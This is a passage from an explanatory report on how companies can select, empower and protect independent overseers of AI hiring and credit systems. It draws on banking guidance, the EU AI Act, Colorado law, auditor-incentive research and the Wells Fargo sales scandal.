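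Even so, a bank does not have to appoint anyone. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a client note from another law firm, stresses that the framework sets no enforceable requirements and creates no new expectations. Banks may adapt the independence of their reviews to factors such as how serious a failure would be, how fast the system changes and how much they rely on a vendor. Reliance on a vendor could lead to less separation where it is needed most. A vendor that updates its model every few weeks gives a bank a practical excuse for lighter review, even though each update could introduce new problems.

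### The EU AI Act

The AI Act applies well beyond banking. It classes most systems that screen job applicants or score people's creditworthiness as high-risk, and divides the duties between the provider and the deployer.

Article 14, on human oversight, is mainly a rule for the provider, who must design the system so that people can oversee it while it runs. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, notice when they are relying on it too readily, disregard single outputs, and stop the system. A recruiter who reviews cases can do all of this.

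Under the same article, when a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, such as a face in a crowd, the deployer generally may not act on the match until two people have each confirmed it. The legislators thus considered a second check and required it only for this use, not for hiring or credit. The rule allows the two people to work in the same office and report to the same manager.

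Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Competence and training correspond to competence in the 2011 banking guidance, and authority and support correspond roughly to influence, but nothing in the list corresponds to incentives. The Act does not address whether the person overseeing a system gains when its results look good.

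The next paragraph of Article 26 settles most of the remaining doubt by preserving the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources for oversight. A company could therefore appoint its head of recruiting to oversee the tool that ranks applicants. If she is trained and can switch the tool off, nothing in the article rules her out, even if her bonus depends on how quickly the company fills vacancies.

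Other parts of Article 26 create work that would suit an overseer, without requiring one. The deployer must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If it has reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. A head of recruiting with 40 vacancies will find it harder to suspend the system than a compliance officer would. The deployer must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. That is long enough for a quarterly audit but too short to compare the tool's rankings with how people perform after a year in the job. An overseer who wants that comparison has to arrange for the company to keep the logs longer, within the limits of data protection law.

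Article 27 requires some deployers to assess a high-risk system's likely effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and anyone who uses AI to score creditworthiness, so it applies to a lender but not to an ordinary private employer. The lender must describe who might suffer harm, how people will oversee the system, and what will happen if harm occurs, including how applicants can complain. It must then notify the authorities of the results, but the lending unit may write the whole assessment itself.

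Providers of hiring and credit systems also check their own work. Before selling a system, a provider must establish that it meets the Act's requirements. For these uses, it does so through what the Act calls internal control, in which the provider examines its own quality management and technical documents and declares that the system conforms, with no outside body involved. For some other systems, the Act uses outside assessors, called notified bodies, and requires them to be independent of the provider. An employer who buys a ranking tool with a declaration of conformity therefore has the vendor's own legally binding statement, not an independent audit.

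For hiring and credit, the AI Act does not require the person who oversees a system to be separate from the team that runs it. EU banks get some separation from banking law, which requires a risk management function independent of the bank's operations, and the Act lets banks meet its monitoring duty by following the governance rules in financial services law. Employers have no equivalent. The closest role in most companies is the data protection officer. EU law bars companies from instructing this officer on how to do the job, but the officer oversees the use of personal data, not the quality of hiring decisions.

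None of the duties for high-risk systems applies yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus came into force six days earlier and postponed them. They will apply to hiring and credit systems from 2 December 2027, and to AI in certain products already covered by EU safety law, such as lifts, from 2 August 2028. A company that appoints an overseer now will have about a year to find out whether the arrangement works before it must comply with Article 26.

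### Colorado's two laws

In the United States, Colorado came closest to imposing a general duty of this kind outside banking. Its 2024 law covered AI systems that played a substantial part in decisions about jobs, loans and other important matters. It would have required deployers to have a risk-management programme that set out the principles, processes and personnel they used to find and reduce discrimination. They would also have had to assess each system's impact and check at least once a year that it was not discriminating.

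That yearly review is effectively an overseer's job. The law allowed the deployer to do it or hire a third party, and did not exclude the operating team, so a recruiting department could have complied by reviewing its own tool every year. Still, someone would have had to examine the tool's results as a whole, which Article 26 of the AI Act does not clearly require.

The legislature postponed the law once, to the end of June 2026, then replaced it in May before it took effect. The new law, which takes effect in January 2027, is narrower and drops the risk-management duties. The only oversight it still requires is human review of decisions about individuals. A case reviewer does that work, so an employer can't treat the reviewer as its overseer.

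Suppose ten of the 60 women whom the ranking tool should have recommended ask for a review, and a careful reviewer reinstates eight. The other 50 never learn that they had grounds to ask, and the tool goes on ranking women too low. The reviews are more useful if the employer sends the results to whoever audits the tool, because eight reversals out of ten, all for women, would be a good reason to calculate the impact ratio.

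For hiring tools, the clearest demand for separation in the United States is a city's and not a state's, since New York City's bias-audit law requires an auditor who is independent. Elsewhere, the rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Who must oversee | Separation from the operating team required? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SR 11-7, US banks | Validators with the right incentives, competence and influence | Expected, though not as an end in itself | Withdrawn in April 2026 |
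| SR 26-2, US banks | Objective experts with standing and influence | "Sufficient independence"; no set structure | Current, not enforceable |
| OCC framework, generative and agentic AI | The bank decides, according to the consequences of failure | No; graver uses may warrant more independent validation | Current, not enforceable |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | People with competence, training, authority and support | No | Applies to hiring and credit from 2 December 2027 |
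| EU AI Act, Article 27 | The deployer assesses the effect on rights; covers lenders but few private employers | No | As above |
| Colorado, 2024 law | The deployer or a third party, in a yearly review | No | Replaced before it took effect |
| Colorado, 2026 law | A person who reviews individual decisions | No separate auditor of the system | Applies from January 2027 |

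## Choosing which function supplies the overseer

Since the law mostly leaves the choice open, a company has to decide for itself who audits a system. It is tempting to pick the department whose name fits, usually Compliance. But a department can be independent of one system and deeply involved in another, so it is safer to start from the system:

1. List who built or bought the system, who runs it, and who gains when its output looks good. For a hiring tool, this might be the vendor, the head of recruiting who signed the contract, the analyst who set the cut-off score, the recruiters, and a sales director with 40 posts to fill.
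2. Strike out the functions these people work in.
3. Test people in the remaining functions for conflicts of interest, competence and standing.
4. Fill the gaps in the best candidate's skills with training, a borrowed analyst or outside help.

Independence comes before skill because skill is easier to add. A company can assign a statistician to help its compliance officer for a week, but it can't remove a recruiter's stake in recruiting. The statistician must also be independent, which rules out the analyst who set the cut-off.

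Everyone in a company gains a little from fast hiring or profitable lending, so without a limit the second step would rule out every function. A reasonable limit is to rule out only functions whose own targets, budget or reputation depend on the system.

### Four tests of independence

Departments are a crude guide, because someone in Compliance today may have been a recruiter last spring. The company therefore has to ask about the person as well. The most detailed rules on this are in the Institute of Internal Auditors' *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024). They bind only internal auditors, but they can be adapted for any overseer:

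| Question about the candidate | The candidate fails if |
|---|---|
| Did they choose, approve, configure or run the system? | They did so in the past 12 months, or their decision is still in force |
| Does their pay depend on its output? | Their bonus or appraisal follows the operating team's results, or that team's managers largely decide it |
| Do they report to its owner? | The person who answers for the system's results is anywhere above them in the reporting line |
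| Will they return to the operating team? | They are on loan from it, or expect to join it within a year |

The Institute of Internal Auditors presumes that auditors are not objective about any activity they were responsible for in the previous 12 months. For an AI system, that period is often too short, because someone who chose a ranking tool three years ago still has a reason to defend that choice for as long as the company uses it.

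On pay, the Institute warns against basing an auditor's appraisal mainly on the opinions of the managers under review or the revenue growth of their department. It also warns against judging auditors by the number of findings they report. An overseer with a target of ten findings a quarter has an incentive to report ten trivial ones rather than spend a month on one serious problem.

The reporting test is harder to apply because in most companies all reporting lines meet at the chief executive, who also wants vacancies filled. The result therefore depends on whether the lines meet lower down. A compliance officer who reports to the general counsel passes if the HR director owns the tool, but fails if legal and HR both report to a chief administrative officer whose bonus depends on hiring targets. Internal audit avoids this problem because its head reports directly to the board.

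The Institute's 12-month presumption covers only where an overseer has worked in the past. Asking whether they will return to their old team also covers the future, which matters because a compliance officer on a six-month loan from recruiting knows that a recruiting manager will write their next appraisal.

Failing any one test should rule a person out, but not necessarily their colleagues. If the head of the function fails, everyone who reports to them also fails.

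The company can easily check competence by giving the candidate last quarter's log from the hiring tool and asking for the selection rates by group, along with a list of what they would need to know before trusting the rates. A good candidate will ask what "closed" means in the log. Standing is harder to test, but the candidate's record helps, because someone who has never got a senior manager to change anything is unlikely to get one to change this system.

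### What each function brings

HR staff know what each job requires, what the log entries mean and which managers ignore the shortlist. But HR normally buys and runs the hiring tool, so the second step excludes it. A company might instead propose an HR pay specialist who has never used the tool. She would pass the first test but fail the third, because she reports to the HR director who signed the contract. The recruiting team should still monitor its own tool between audits. HR can rarely test a credit model, but it can explain how the lending unit's bonuses work.

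The legal department has a deeper conflict. Its lawyers know discrimination law and can predict what a regulator or a rejected applicant's lawyer will ask for, but they also have a duty to defend the company. When an audit finds an impact ratio of 0.70, a company lawyer has to tell the company about the problem and also limit how much an opponent could use the result in court.

Legal privilege can limit the damage by letting a company withhold confidential communications with its lawyers from a court or an opponent. If Legal commissions the audit in order to give legal advice, the company may be able to keep the report secret. Privilege has a proper purpose, which is to help people speak frankly to their lawyers. But a company can lose the protection by sharing a privileged report widely, so Legal has a reason to show it to as few people as possible. The recruiters who need to fix the tool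 may get only a vague instruction, and the next overseer may never learn that an earlier audit found the problem.

Privilege also protects less than companies may hope. In US courts, it covers communications but not the underlying facts, so an opponent can still demand the tool's log and calculate the same ratio. A company would do better to have the overseer audit on a fixed schedule and write ordinary reports, and have Legal commission a separate privileged analysis when it expects a claim. In the regular audit, lawyers are most useful as advisers on which groups to compare and what the law requires, but they should not decide whether a finding goes into the report.

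Risk Management usually has the people best able to test a model, which makes it the natural choice for a credit model that another unit built. Its weakness is that it tends to look for harm to the company rather than to applicants. Schuett observes that risk teams at big technology companies are mostly concerned with business risks such as lawsuits and damage to reputation. At a bank, the loss figures include borrowers who default but not good applicants whom the model refused. If Risk Management supplies the overseer, the company should make harm to applicants an explicit part of the job, for example by requiring every report to cover the people the model refused. For a hiring tool, risk analysts can do the statistics but need help with employment law. They may also give the tool a low priority, since a few bad hires cost a bank far less than a bad loan book.

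Compliance is usually the best choice for a hiring tool. Its staff know the rules and are used to telling managers things they don't want to hear. They are less likely to have statistical skills, but the company can add those. For a credit model, a compliance officer can examine fair lending while a risk analyst tests the predictions, as long as one of them leads the whole audit.

The usual problem with Compliance is that it has already approved the system. If a compliance officer approved the tool in January and finds an impact ratio of 0.70 in June, she is partly judging her own work. The Institute of Internal Auditors calls the likely result self-review bias, a lack of critical perspective that can lead people to overlook their own mistakes. Schuett puts legal and compliance staff in the first line if they are responsible for ensuring compliance. By that standard, an officer who can approve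 or veto a tool is part of the operation.

A large Compliance department can have one officer approve a tool and another audit it, provided neither reports to the other. If the head of Compliance signed the approval, the whole department fails the reporting test for that tool. The simplest remedy is to name the overseer before the company buys anything. The overseer can then question the vendor and insist on access to the data, but someone else makes the decision.

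Internal audit is the most independent of these functions, and its staff know how to gather evidence from reluctant people. It can lose that independence by helping to design what it later audits. Suppose a recruiting manager asks an internal auditor what should trigger an alarm in the hiring tool, and the auditor chooses an impact ratio of 0.75. A year later, the same auditor has to judge whether the alarm works, and is unlikely to start by asking whether 0.75 was too low.

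Some organisations ban such work outright. The City of Sarasota in Florida, for instance, does not let its internal auditors implement controls or develop systems. The Institute of Internal Auditors is less strict about advice, and lets an audit department audit something it once advised on if the department's head confirms that the advice does not impair objectivity and assigns staff accordingly. An auditor can safely point out that the recruiting team has no alarm, but the team should choose its threshold.

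Another reason not to make internal audit the regular overseer of every system is that its job in the three lines model includes checking the second line. If it does the second line's work, nobody inside the company is left to check that work. Internal audit fits best when the other functions are compromised, or as an occasional check on an overseer from Compliance or Risk Management.

### Two hard cases

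Suppose a firm with 60 employees has one HR manager, who chose the ranking tool, set it up and runs it. The firm has no lawyer, compliance officer or auditor, so the finance manager is probably the best candidate for overseer. His only part in acquiring the tool was paying the invoice, his bonus depends on the firm's overall profit, he reports to the managing director, and he has no plans to work in HR. He therefore passes all four tests. However, he uses the tool to fill vacancies in his own team, and the managing director should oversee its use for those.

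He should also report his findings to the managing director, since the Institute of Internal Auditors accepts that the head of an organisation without a board can take the board's place. The two managers probably know each other well, which no procedure can prevent in a firm of this size, but they can record the relationship so that the managing director can take it into account.

The finance manager's bigger problem is the small number of applicants. If the tool recommends 10 of 25 men and 4 of 15 women, the impact ratio is 0.67. Recommending one more woman would raise it to 0.83, above the 0.80 threshold. He will have to combine several quarters of data for similar jobs and read many files himself. A day or two a year with an outside employment lawyer or statistician would help, as long as the managing director, not the HR manager, hires that person.

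In the second case, the company has plenty of specialists, but they may not be independent of the system. A bank's chief risk officer is responsible for challenging the lending unit, but her own staff built the credit model that the unit uses. Her pay doesn't depend on lending volume, so she has no obvious reason to want the model to approve more loans, but she fails the first test because she answers for the model's design. All the validators in her department, even those who never worked on the model, fail the third test because they report to her. Compliance also fails the third test if its head reports to her, as happens at some banks.

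For the first audit, the bank's internal audit department could hire and supervise an outside modeller. For a permanent solution, the bank could move the developers into the lending unit, which would leave Risk Management free to challenge them, or have the validators for this model report to the board's risk committee. Moving the developers is cleaner but takes longer to work. Even if they move in January, the chief risk officer remains responsible for the design in use, so she should stay out of the audit until the bank has substantially rebuilt or replaced the model.

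### When to go outside, and who pays

A company should look for an outside auditor when nobody inside passes the tests, when the insiders who pass can't learn the work in time, or when the findings could implicate the top executives. Sometimes the law determines the choice, as in New York City, which has its own definition of an independent auditor for hiring tools. But Schuett notes that outside auditors may lack context, that companies may be reluctant to share sensitive information with them, and that their audits typically cover a single point in time.

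They also bring a new conflict of interest. If the audited company chooses and pays the auditor, an auditor who reports bad news may lose the client. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from factories in Gujarat, India.

Since 1996, Gujarat has required certain highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit of their emissions. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, with some safeguards. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could withdraw the certification of auditors who filed false reports. Even so, *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit. A proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so presumably many auditors were not taking all the measurements.

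The researchers worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment covering 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. About half, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the others, the researchers assigned an auditor at random and paid a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges went back unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings. In the second year, the auditors whose readings came closest to the engineers' earned more.

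Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air. When engineers measured a sample of the same plants, 59% exceeded it. Most of the auditors' figures fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more pollution under the new one, so the improvement did not come from choosing more honest firms. The new system also reduced the plants' average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, almost entirely because the worst polluters, which faced the heaviest penalties, cleaned up. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed.

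Because plants were assigned to the new system at random, this is stronger evidence about an auditor's incentives than any of the lending studies. It can't show which part of the package produced the results. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that the pay mattered, but all the auditors in the new system got it at once, so there was no randomised comparison. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another, because a plant could still bribe an auditor assigned by someone else if nobody repeated the measurements, and even with repeat measurements, auditors would still gain from a reputation for leniency if they weren't assigned at random.

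The researchers caution that the results may not apply to other industries. One difference is that pollution is a physical quantity, so two honest teams should get similar readings. Auditors of a hiring tool can honestly disagree about whom to count as an applicant or which jobs to group together. A second auditor can catch invented or miscalculated figures, but is less likely to settle whether the first one made lenient choices.

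A company can still copy much of the design. The recruiting team should have no say in choosing, paying or reappointing the auditor. The board's audit committee can do this instead, with a fee fixed in advance that covers the full cost of the work. The committee can appoint the auditor for several years, so that one unfavorable report doesn't end the contract. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where an auditor needs time to learn the client's business. The committee can also have someone else repeat a random part of each audit. The company would still be paying for its own audit, so these steps weaken the conflict of interest but don't remove it.

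### Internal audit at AI developers

Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, argues that the companies building the most capable AI models need an internal audit team independent of senior management to examine their safety work, not just audits by other employees.

The argument rests on incentives much like those of the recruiting team. The people who develop a model often run its safety tests during training and also want to release it. Several developers have promised to pause if their safeguards are too weak for what a model can do. A pause would be extremely costly, so the staff involved have a strong reason to conclude that the safeguards are good enough. Internal auditors could ask which tests the company decided not to run and challenge generous readings of the results. They could also tell the board how far to trust executives' reports and give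 whistleblowers someone to approach.

Schuett acknowledges three limits of internal audit. It slows decisions down. Senior managers can influence it informally, which is why he also wants outside reviewers. And its value depends on the people who do it, few of whom know both AI and auditing, so he suggests hiring from both fields and training each group in the other field.

Schuett's case is plausible, but the evidence that internal audit reduces harm is thin. His paper on the three lines cites a survey of 37 heads of internal audit at multinational companies in Germany, which found that managers of audited units perceived a greater decline in risk than managers of unaudited units. However, an audit may reassure managers without reducing the actual risk.

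Schuett found no sign, in public information up to 2024, that any leading developer had an internal audit function. Anthropic, one of those developers, has since put more weight on outside review. Under its voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, July 2026), the company publishes "Risk Reports" on the dangers of its models and aims to have independent outsiders review them. Once its models can automate AI research or dramatically speed it up, it plans to have at least one "expert, experienced, credible, candid and disinterested external party" review these reports. Candor is a useful addition to the usual criteria because an independent, competent reviewer may still soften criticism out of politeness.

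Anthropic has also addressed part of the problem that Duflo and colleagues studied. Since April 2026, according to Anthropic (2026), its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect some of the company's directors, can request an outside review and must approve the company's choice of reviewer. Management still proposes the reviewer but can no longer choose a lenient one on its own. An employer could similarly have its audit committee approve the auditor whom Compliance proposes. Outside review of a published report would not replace the team Schuett has in mind, whose members could sit in on meetings and interview staff before the company reached its conclusions.

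## The authority to escalate concerns and get changes made

An overseer can be fully independent and still change nothing, because the people who run the system can promise to look into a concern and then carry on as before, much as managers at the American bank Wells Fargo did for years.

### What Wells Fargo's risk officers knew

Wells Fargo's retail arm, the Community Bank, set its branch staff steep sales targets, which some met by opening accounts that customers had never asked for. Between January 2011 and March 2016, Wells Fargo fired about 5,300 employees for breaking its sales rules. The company's independent directors hired a law firm to investigate and published the results in the *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017).

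Michael Loughlin, the chief risk officer, led the central risk staff. The directors found that he had no "line authority or directive power" to make the business units change anything. He could try to persuade them, or take a problem to the chief executive or the board. He depended for information on the Community Bank's own risk officer, but she reported to Carrie Tolstedt, the unit head he was supposed to challenge.

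In 2012 Lisa Stevens, a senior manager on the West Coast, told Loughlin that the sales goals were unrealistic. He summoned the Community Bank to a meeting of the bank's risk management committee that September and sent questions in advance, including how managers knew a sale benefited the customer. The presenters used a lot of jargon, gave few figures and dismissed some of the questions. Tolstedt later told Stevens to stop talking to Loughlin and to "toe the line".

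In October Loughlin wrote to the Community Bank's head of planning, wondering whether the goals led staff to sell things that were not in customers' interests. He ended the email with "Just thinking out loud." He also invited Tolstedt's head of HR to explain to the committee why so many branch staff were leaving. Tolstedt objected, and the committee did not hear the presentation until June 2013.

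Other people knew about parts of the problem. The officer in charge of operational risk knew that the Community Bank fired about 1,000 people a year over sales practices, but thought this was low for its size. Loughlin heard the figure in April 2014 and was alarmed. The company's lawyers watched the cost of lawsuits by dismissed employees, which was small. HR had a lot of information in its systems but never put it together. When the board's risk committee asked in May 2015 for the total number of dismissals, managers said 230, although the bank had fired 1,327 people for sales practice violations in 2014 alone.

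Loughlin needed more power, but he was also slow to use the power he had. He could have gone to the board in 2012 but did not do so until early 2014. In his self-review for 2013 he wrote, "I should have pushed harder." By the end of 2014 he thought Tolstedt was making good progress, and in February 2015 the bank's risk report to the board lowered its rating of the danger from high to medium. Los Angeles sued the bank three months later.

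The directors had an interest in blaming managers more than themselves, and Tolstedt declined, on legal advice, to give them an interview. Their verdict on who was to blame is therefore easier to dispute than the emails and dates. They admitted that they should have centralised the risk staff sooner and pressed harder for new leadership at the Community Bank, but Bloxham (2017), in *Here’s How Wells Fargo’s Board Of Directors Just Failed Customers*, judged that they had failed to get at the root causes.

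### Banks whose risk officers had more standing

In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2012) tried to measure how much a risk officer's standing matters, using data on 72 listed American bank holding companies (companies that own banks) from 1994 to 2009. They combined six facts about each company into a single index for each year. Four concerned the chief risk officer: whether the company had one, whether that person was an executive officer, whether he or she was among the five best-paid executives, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two were whether the board's risk committee included an independent director with experience in finance, and whether it met more often than the average committee.

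Their main outcome was tail risk, the average fall in a company's share price on its worst 5% of trading days in a year, which averaged 4.7% across the sample. A company whose index was one standard deviation higher had 5.4% lower tail risk the following year, or a fall of about 4.4% instead of 4.7%. When the researchers compared each company only with itself in other years, tail risk was 13.2% lower, or a fall of about 4.1%. Companies that scored one standard deviation higher before the financial crisis had 10.64% lower tail risk in 2007 and 2008. They also had a smaller share of bad loans.

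These differences are modest, and the risk officers may not have caused them. A cautious bank might give its risk officer a high rank and also make safer loans. Comparing each company with itself over time removes any lasting difference in caution, but a bank that has had a bad year might promote its risk officer and cut its risks at the same time. To get around this, Ellul and Yerramilli predicted each company's index from how much other companies of similar size had raised theirs after the Russian financial crisis of 1998. The link with lower risk remained. But companies of similar size often have similar businesses, and the researchers think it is very difficult to separate the two explanations.

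They also couldn't tell which part of the index mattered. During the crisis, the experience and activity of the board's risk committee seemed to explain the lower tail risk and healthier loans better than the risk officer's relative pay did. When they compared each company with itself over the whole period, neither had a significant effect on its own.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 allowed a cleaner test of whether risk oversight roles reduce bank risk. It required listed bank holding companies with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion to have a chief risk officer as well. Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2019), in *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*, compared companies that had to create these roles with companies that already had them. They found no sign that the new roles reduced risk, and weak evidence that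 a chief risk officer increased it. Comparing companies just above and just below the $50 billion threshold could not confirm the result for risk officers, because too few companies were close to it (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2023).

The two studies are compatible if a risk officer's influence matters more than the title. A bank can satisfy the law by appointing a risk officer who has no influence, and a company that appoints an overseer the same way should expect the same result. But Dodd-Frank introduced many other rules at the same time, which may have hidden a real effect.

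Both studies measured risk to shareholders, which is a poor guide to how a company treats its customers. Wells Fargo's managers believed that leaving risk management to the business units had helped the bank get through the 2008 crisis with relatively little damage, but the same arrangement helped the sales abuses continue.

### Five powers

An overseer needs the following powers, in rising order:

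| Power | What fails without it |
|---|---|
| Access to data, logs, staff and the vendor's documents | The operating team decides what the overseer sees |
| A written reply to every finding by a deadline | The team can let a finding lapse without ever rejecting it |
| A direct line to senior management and the board | The system's owner can soften or delay bad news |
| A hold on the system | The system goes on harming people while managers argue |
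| A route to the regulator | Nobody can act if top management is the obstacle |

Access has to include people, so a company should tell its staff that they can speak to the overseer without asking permission. Tolstedt tried to cut Loughlin off from a manager who was willing to talk. If the company bought the system, access also depends on the contract. After an embarrassing audit, a vendor has little reason to hand over its test results and change records unless the contract gives the company the right to see them.

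An overseer should send each finding to the operating team in writing and set a date for a written reply, in which the team either commits to a fix or disputes the finding with evidence. Writing a reply takes almost no effort, and if none arrives by that date, the finding should go up a level automatically. In 2012, by contrast, the leader of a project team at Wells Fargo delivered the team's recommendations orally. The team recommended that the Community Bank stop raising its sales goals, drop its targets for referrals by tellers and consider changing its bonus plan. The Community Bank lowered its overall goals slightly for 2013 and kept the referral targets.

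A direct line to the board lets directors read the overseer's own report instead of a manager's summary. When Tolstedt reported to Wells Fargo's full board in October 2015, many directors thought she was playing the problem down. A separate account from an overseer would have given them something to check hers against. The overseer should also meet a committee of the board at least once a year without executives present.

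The route to the regulator is for cases when the company's leaders refuse to listen. In an earlier version of their paper, Ellul and Yerramilli (2010) mention David Andrukonis, a risk manager at the American mortgage company Freddie Mac, who tried to alert senior managers to the dangers of subprime loans but could not restrain them. Someone in that position can go to the board, but if the board sides with management, nobody is left to ask inside the company. The company should state in writing that the overseer may contact the regulator once the board has had a chance to respond, or immediately if the law requires it or people are in serious danger.

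### Whether the overseer should be able to stop a system

The power to impose a hold is the hardest of these to design. If the overseer can only recommend, the operating team loses nothing by refusing. While the two sides argue, the tool keeps ranking women too low and the recruiters still fill their vacancies on time. By contrast, Berg's risk managers, whose reviews cut mortgage defaults, could refuse a loan outright.

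But an overseer with a permanent veto has the same conflict as a compliance officer who approved the hiring tool, because choosing not to stop it amounts to approving it. The recruiters may worry less about fairness because they assume Compliance would have stopped the tool if anything were wrong. The overseer may also be too quick to use the veto, since they would be blamed for a harmful tool but wouldn't bear the consequences of slower hiring. And if the overseer stops the tool, the recruiters have to sort 1,000 applications by hand, and perhaps nobody has measured their biases.

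An overseer who only gives advice, to avoid responsibility for the decision, may still be blamed for it. In February 2017, Wells Fargo's board cancelled the 2016 bonuses of eight senior executives, including the heads of Risk, Law, HR and Audit, and reduced their share awards. The cuts came to about $32 million. The board cited the senior leaders' collective accountability.

A temporary hold is a reasonable compromise. The overseer can stop the system or limit its use for, say, 30 days, and senior management can lift the hold at any time by giving its reasons in writing. The main benefit is that the system stays restricted until the 30 days run out or someone senior takes responsibility for restarting it. If the overseer could only make recommendations, the system would keep running while managers put off the decision. The overseer also has less of a stake in defending the final decision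 later because someone else makes it.

Holds are weak against a determined chief executive, who can lift every one. John Stumpf, then chief executive of Wells Fargo, was the main champion of its sales culture. If Loughlin had been able to suspend the sales goals in September 2012, Stumpf would probably have restored them within days. But he would have had to write down why, and the board could have read his reasons more than a year before it first saw sales practices on its list of noteworthy risks. This only works if the board receives a copy of every decision to lift a hold, and if someone other than the system's owner makes that decision.

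Most findings also don't require stopping the system entirely. The overseer of a credit model could instead require a person to review each refusal, or have the lending unit return to the previous version. The case for letting overseers halt a system rests more on reasoning than on evidence. Ellul and Yerramilli's index did not record whether a risk officer could halt an activity, so their study can't show whether this power helps.

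### One escalation from finding to decision

Suppose the compliance officer who audits the hiring tool has all five powers. On Monday 1 March 2027, day 0, she sends the recruiting team a finding that, for one type of job last quarter, the tool recommended 300 of 600 men and 140 of 400 women, an impact ratio of 0.70. She asks for a written reply within ten days.

The head of recruiting replies on 11 March, day 10, accepting the figures but proposing no change. The job requires a certificate, and fewer of the women have it.

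The compliance officer checks this explanation. The tool recommends only applicants with the certificate, which 500 of the men and 320 of the women hold. Among certificate holders, it recommended 60% of the men and 44% of the women, a ratio of 0.73, so the certificate accounts for very little of the difference. She also notices that many of the qualified women it turned down had a gap in their employment.

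On 16 March, day 15, she sends the team these results and imposes a hold. The recruiters can keep using the tool, but for this job they must read every file marked "do not recommend" before they reject anyone. The HR director, who owns the tool, objects three days later. At last quarter's volume, his team would have to read 560 files, which would take about 47 hours at five minutes each.

The HR director and the compliance officer can't agree, so the dispute goes to the company's risk committee on 30 March, day 29. The finance director chairs it. Each side presents its case and leaves before the vote. If the HR director chaired the committee, he could put the item last on the agenda or sum up the discussion in his own favour.

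The committee accepts the finding. It gives the HR director until 31 May, day 91, to have the vendor stop the tool from penalising employment gaps. Until then, it narrows the hold to qualified applicants with such a gap, about 150 files a quarter, which take 12 to 13 hours to read. It also has the recruiters reopen last quarter's rejections in this group.

This decision leaves some risk. The tool may be ranking women too low for another reason that nobody has found, and women without a gap will get no second look before 31 May. The finance director signs a record that describes this risk, gives the committee's reasons and names her as the person who accepted the risk for the company. A named person is more likely to read the record before signing it, and can't say later that nobody told her. Company lawyers may dislike the record because an opponent could obtain it in a lawsuit, but a warning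 that the company ignored without explanation would probably look worse.

The acceptance expires on 31 May. The compliance officer then recalculates the ratio from the latest applications, and if it is still low, the committee has to decide again.

### Protecting the overseer

The compliance officer has made extra work for the HR director and won a dispute with him in front of his colleagues. He may well be able to retaliate, so the company has to protect her. The board or chief executive should set her budget a year in advance and include enough for an outside statistician. Nobody in the operating team should influence her pay, and the company should not be able to dismiss, demote or move her for doing her job.

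EU law already gives most of this protection to data protection officers, whom many organisations must appoint under the General Data Protection Regulation. Article 38 bars the organisation from instructing the officer on how to do the job and requires it to provide the necessary resources and access. The officer reports directly to the highest level of management, and the organisation may not dismiss or penalise the officer for performing these duties. The officer is also the data protection authority's point of contact, but can only advise the organisation, not veto its decisions.

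An employer who wants to remove a data protection officer can look for some other reason. German law makes this harder by allowing removal only for just cause. Germany's Federal Labour Court held in *9 AZR 621/19* (June 2023) that this stricter protection is compatible with EU law.

A related case involved an employee of X-FAB Dresden, a German chip maker, who was both its data protection officer and the chair of its works council, which represents the staff. The company removed him as data protection officer because it saw a conflict of interest between the two roles, and he sued. The lower courts sided with him, according to Mondaq's *Dismissal of the data protection officer from office*, but the Federal Labour Court asked the EU Court of Justice (CJEU) how to recognise such a conflict.

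The CJEU ruled in *X-FAB Dresden* (2023) that a data protection officer has a conflict of interest if another role involves deciding why and how the organisation processes personal data. National courts have to judge this case by case. *Two hats, many clashes*, a note on the judgment by the law firm Matheson, gives the example of an officer who is also chief operating officer or chief technology officer.

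The Federal Labour Court then ruled against the employee. In *9 AZR 383/19* (2023), it held that the chair of a works council cannot also be the company's data protection officer, and that the conflict of interest justified removing him from the latter post. A works council decides why and how it uses personal data, and its chair represents it in carrying out those decisions. The court left open whether an ordinary council member could serve as data protection officer.

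Applied to an AI system, the CJEU's test rules out much the same people as asking who chose or configured the system, such as a compliance officer who sets the hiring tool's cut-off score. The test also suggests a limit on an overseer's power to put a tool on hold. She is still checking the tool if she restricts it while others decide its future. But if she can also dictate a new cut-off score as a condition of lifting the hold, she has begun to decide how the tool works.

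The data protection officer's legal safeguards do not extend to someone who only audits AI systems, so the company has to write its own into the overseer's letter of appointment, for example by requiring a board committee to approve any dismissal, transfer or pay cut. The letter should also list the other duties that the overseer may not take on. In the X-FAB case, which concerned whether an employee's two jobs were compatible, about five years passed between the first court's judgment and the last.

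## Auditing a hiring system

An overseer who can get a hiring tool changed still has to find out whether it needs changing. Suppose a retailer buys a tool to screen applicants for its call centre, and a compliance officer who had no part in the purchase audits it after the first quarter. An overseer from the legal department would take the same steps but would also have to deal with questions of legal privilege. If the call centre were in New York City, the retailer would also need a yearly audit by an outsider. The published audits show that an audit can meet the formal requirements and still leave out a lot.

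### Where the tool ranks or rejects people

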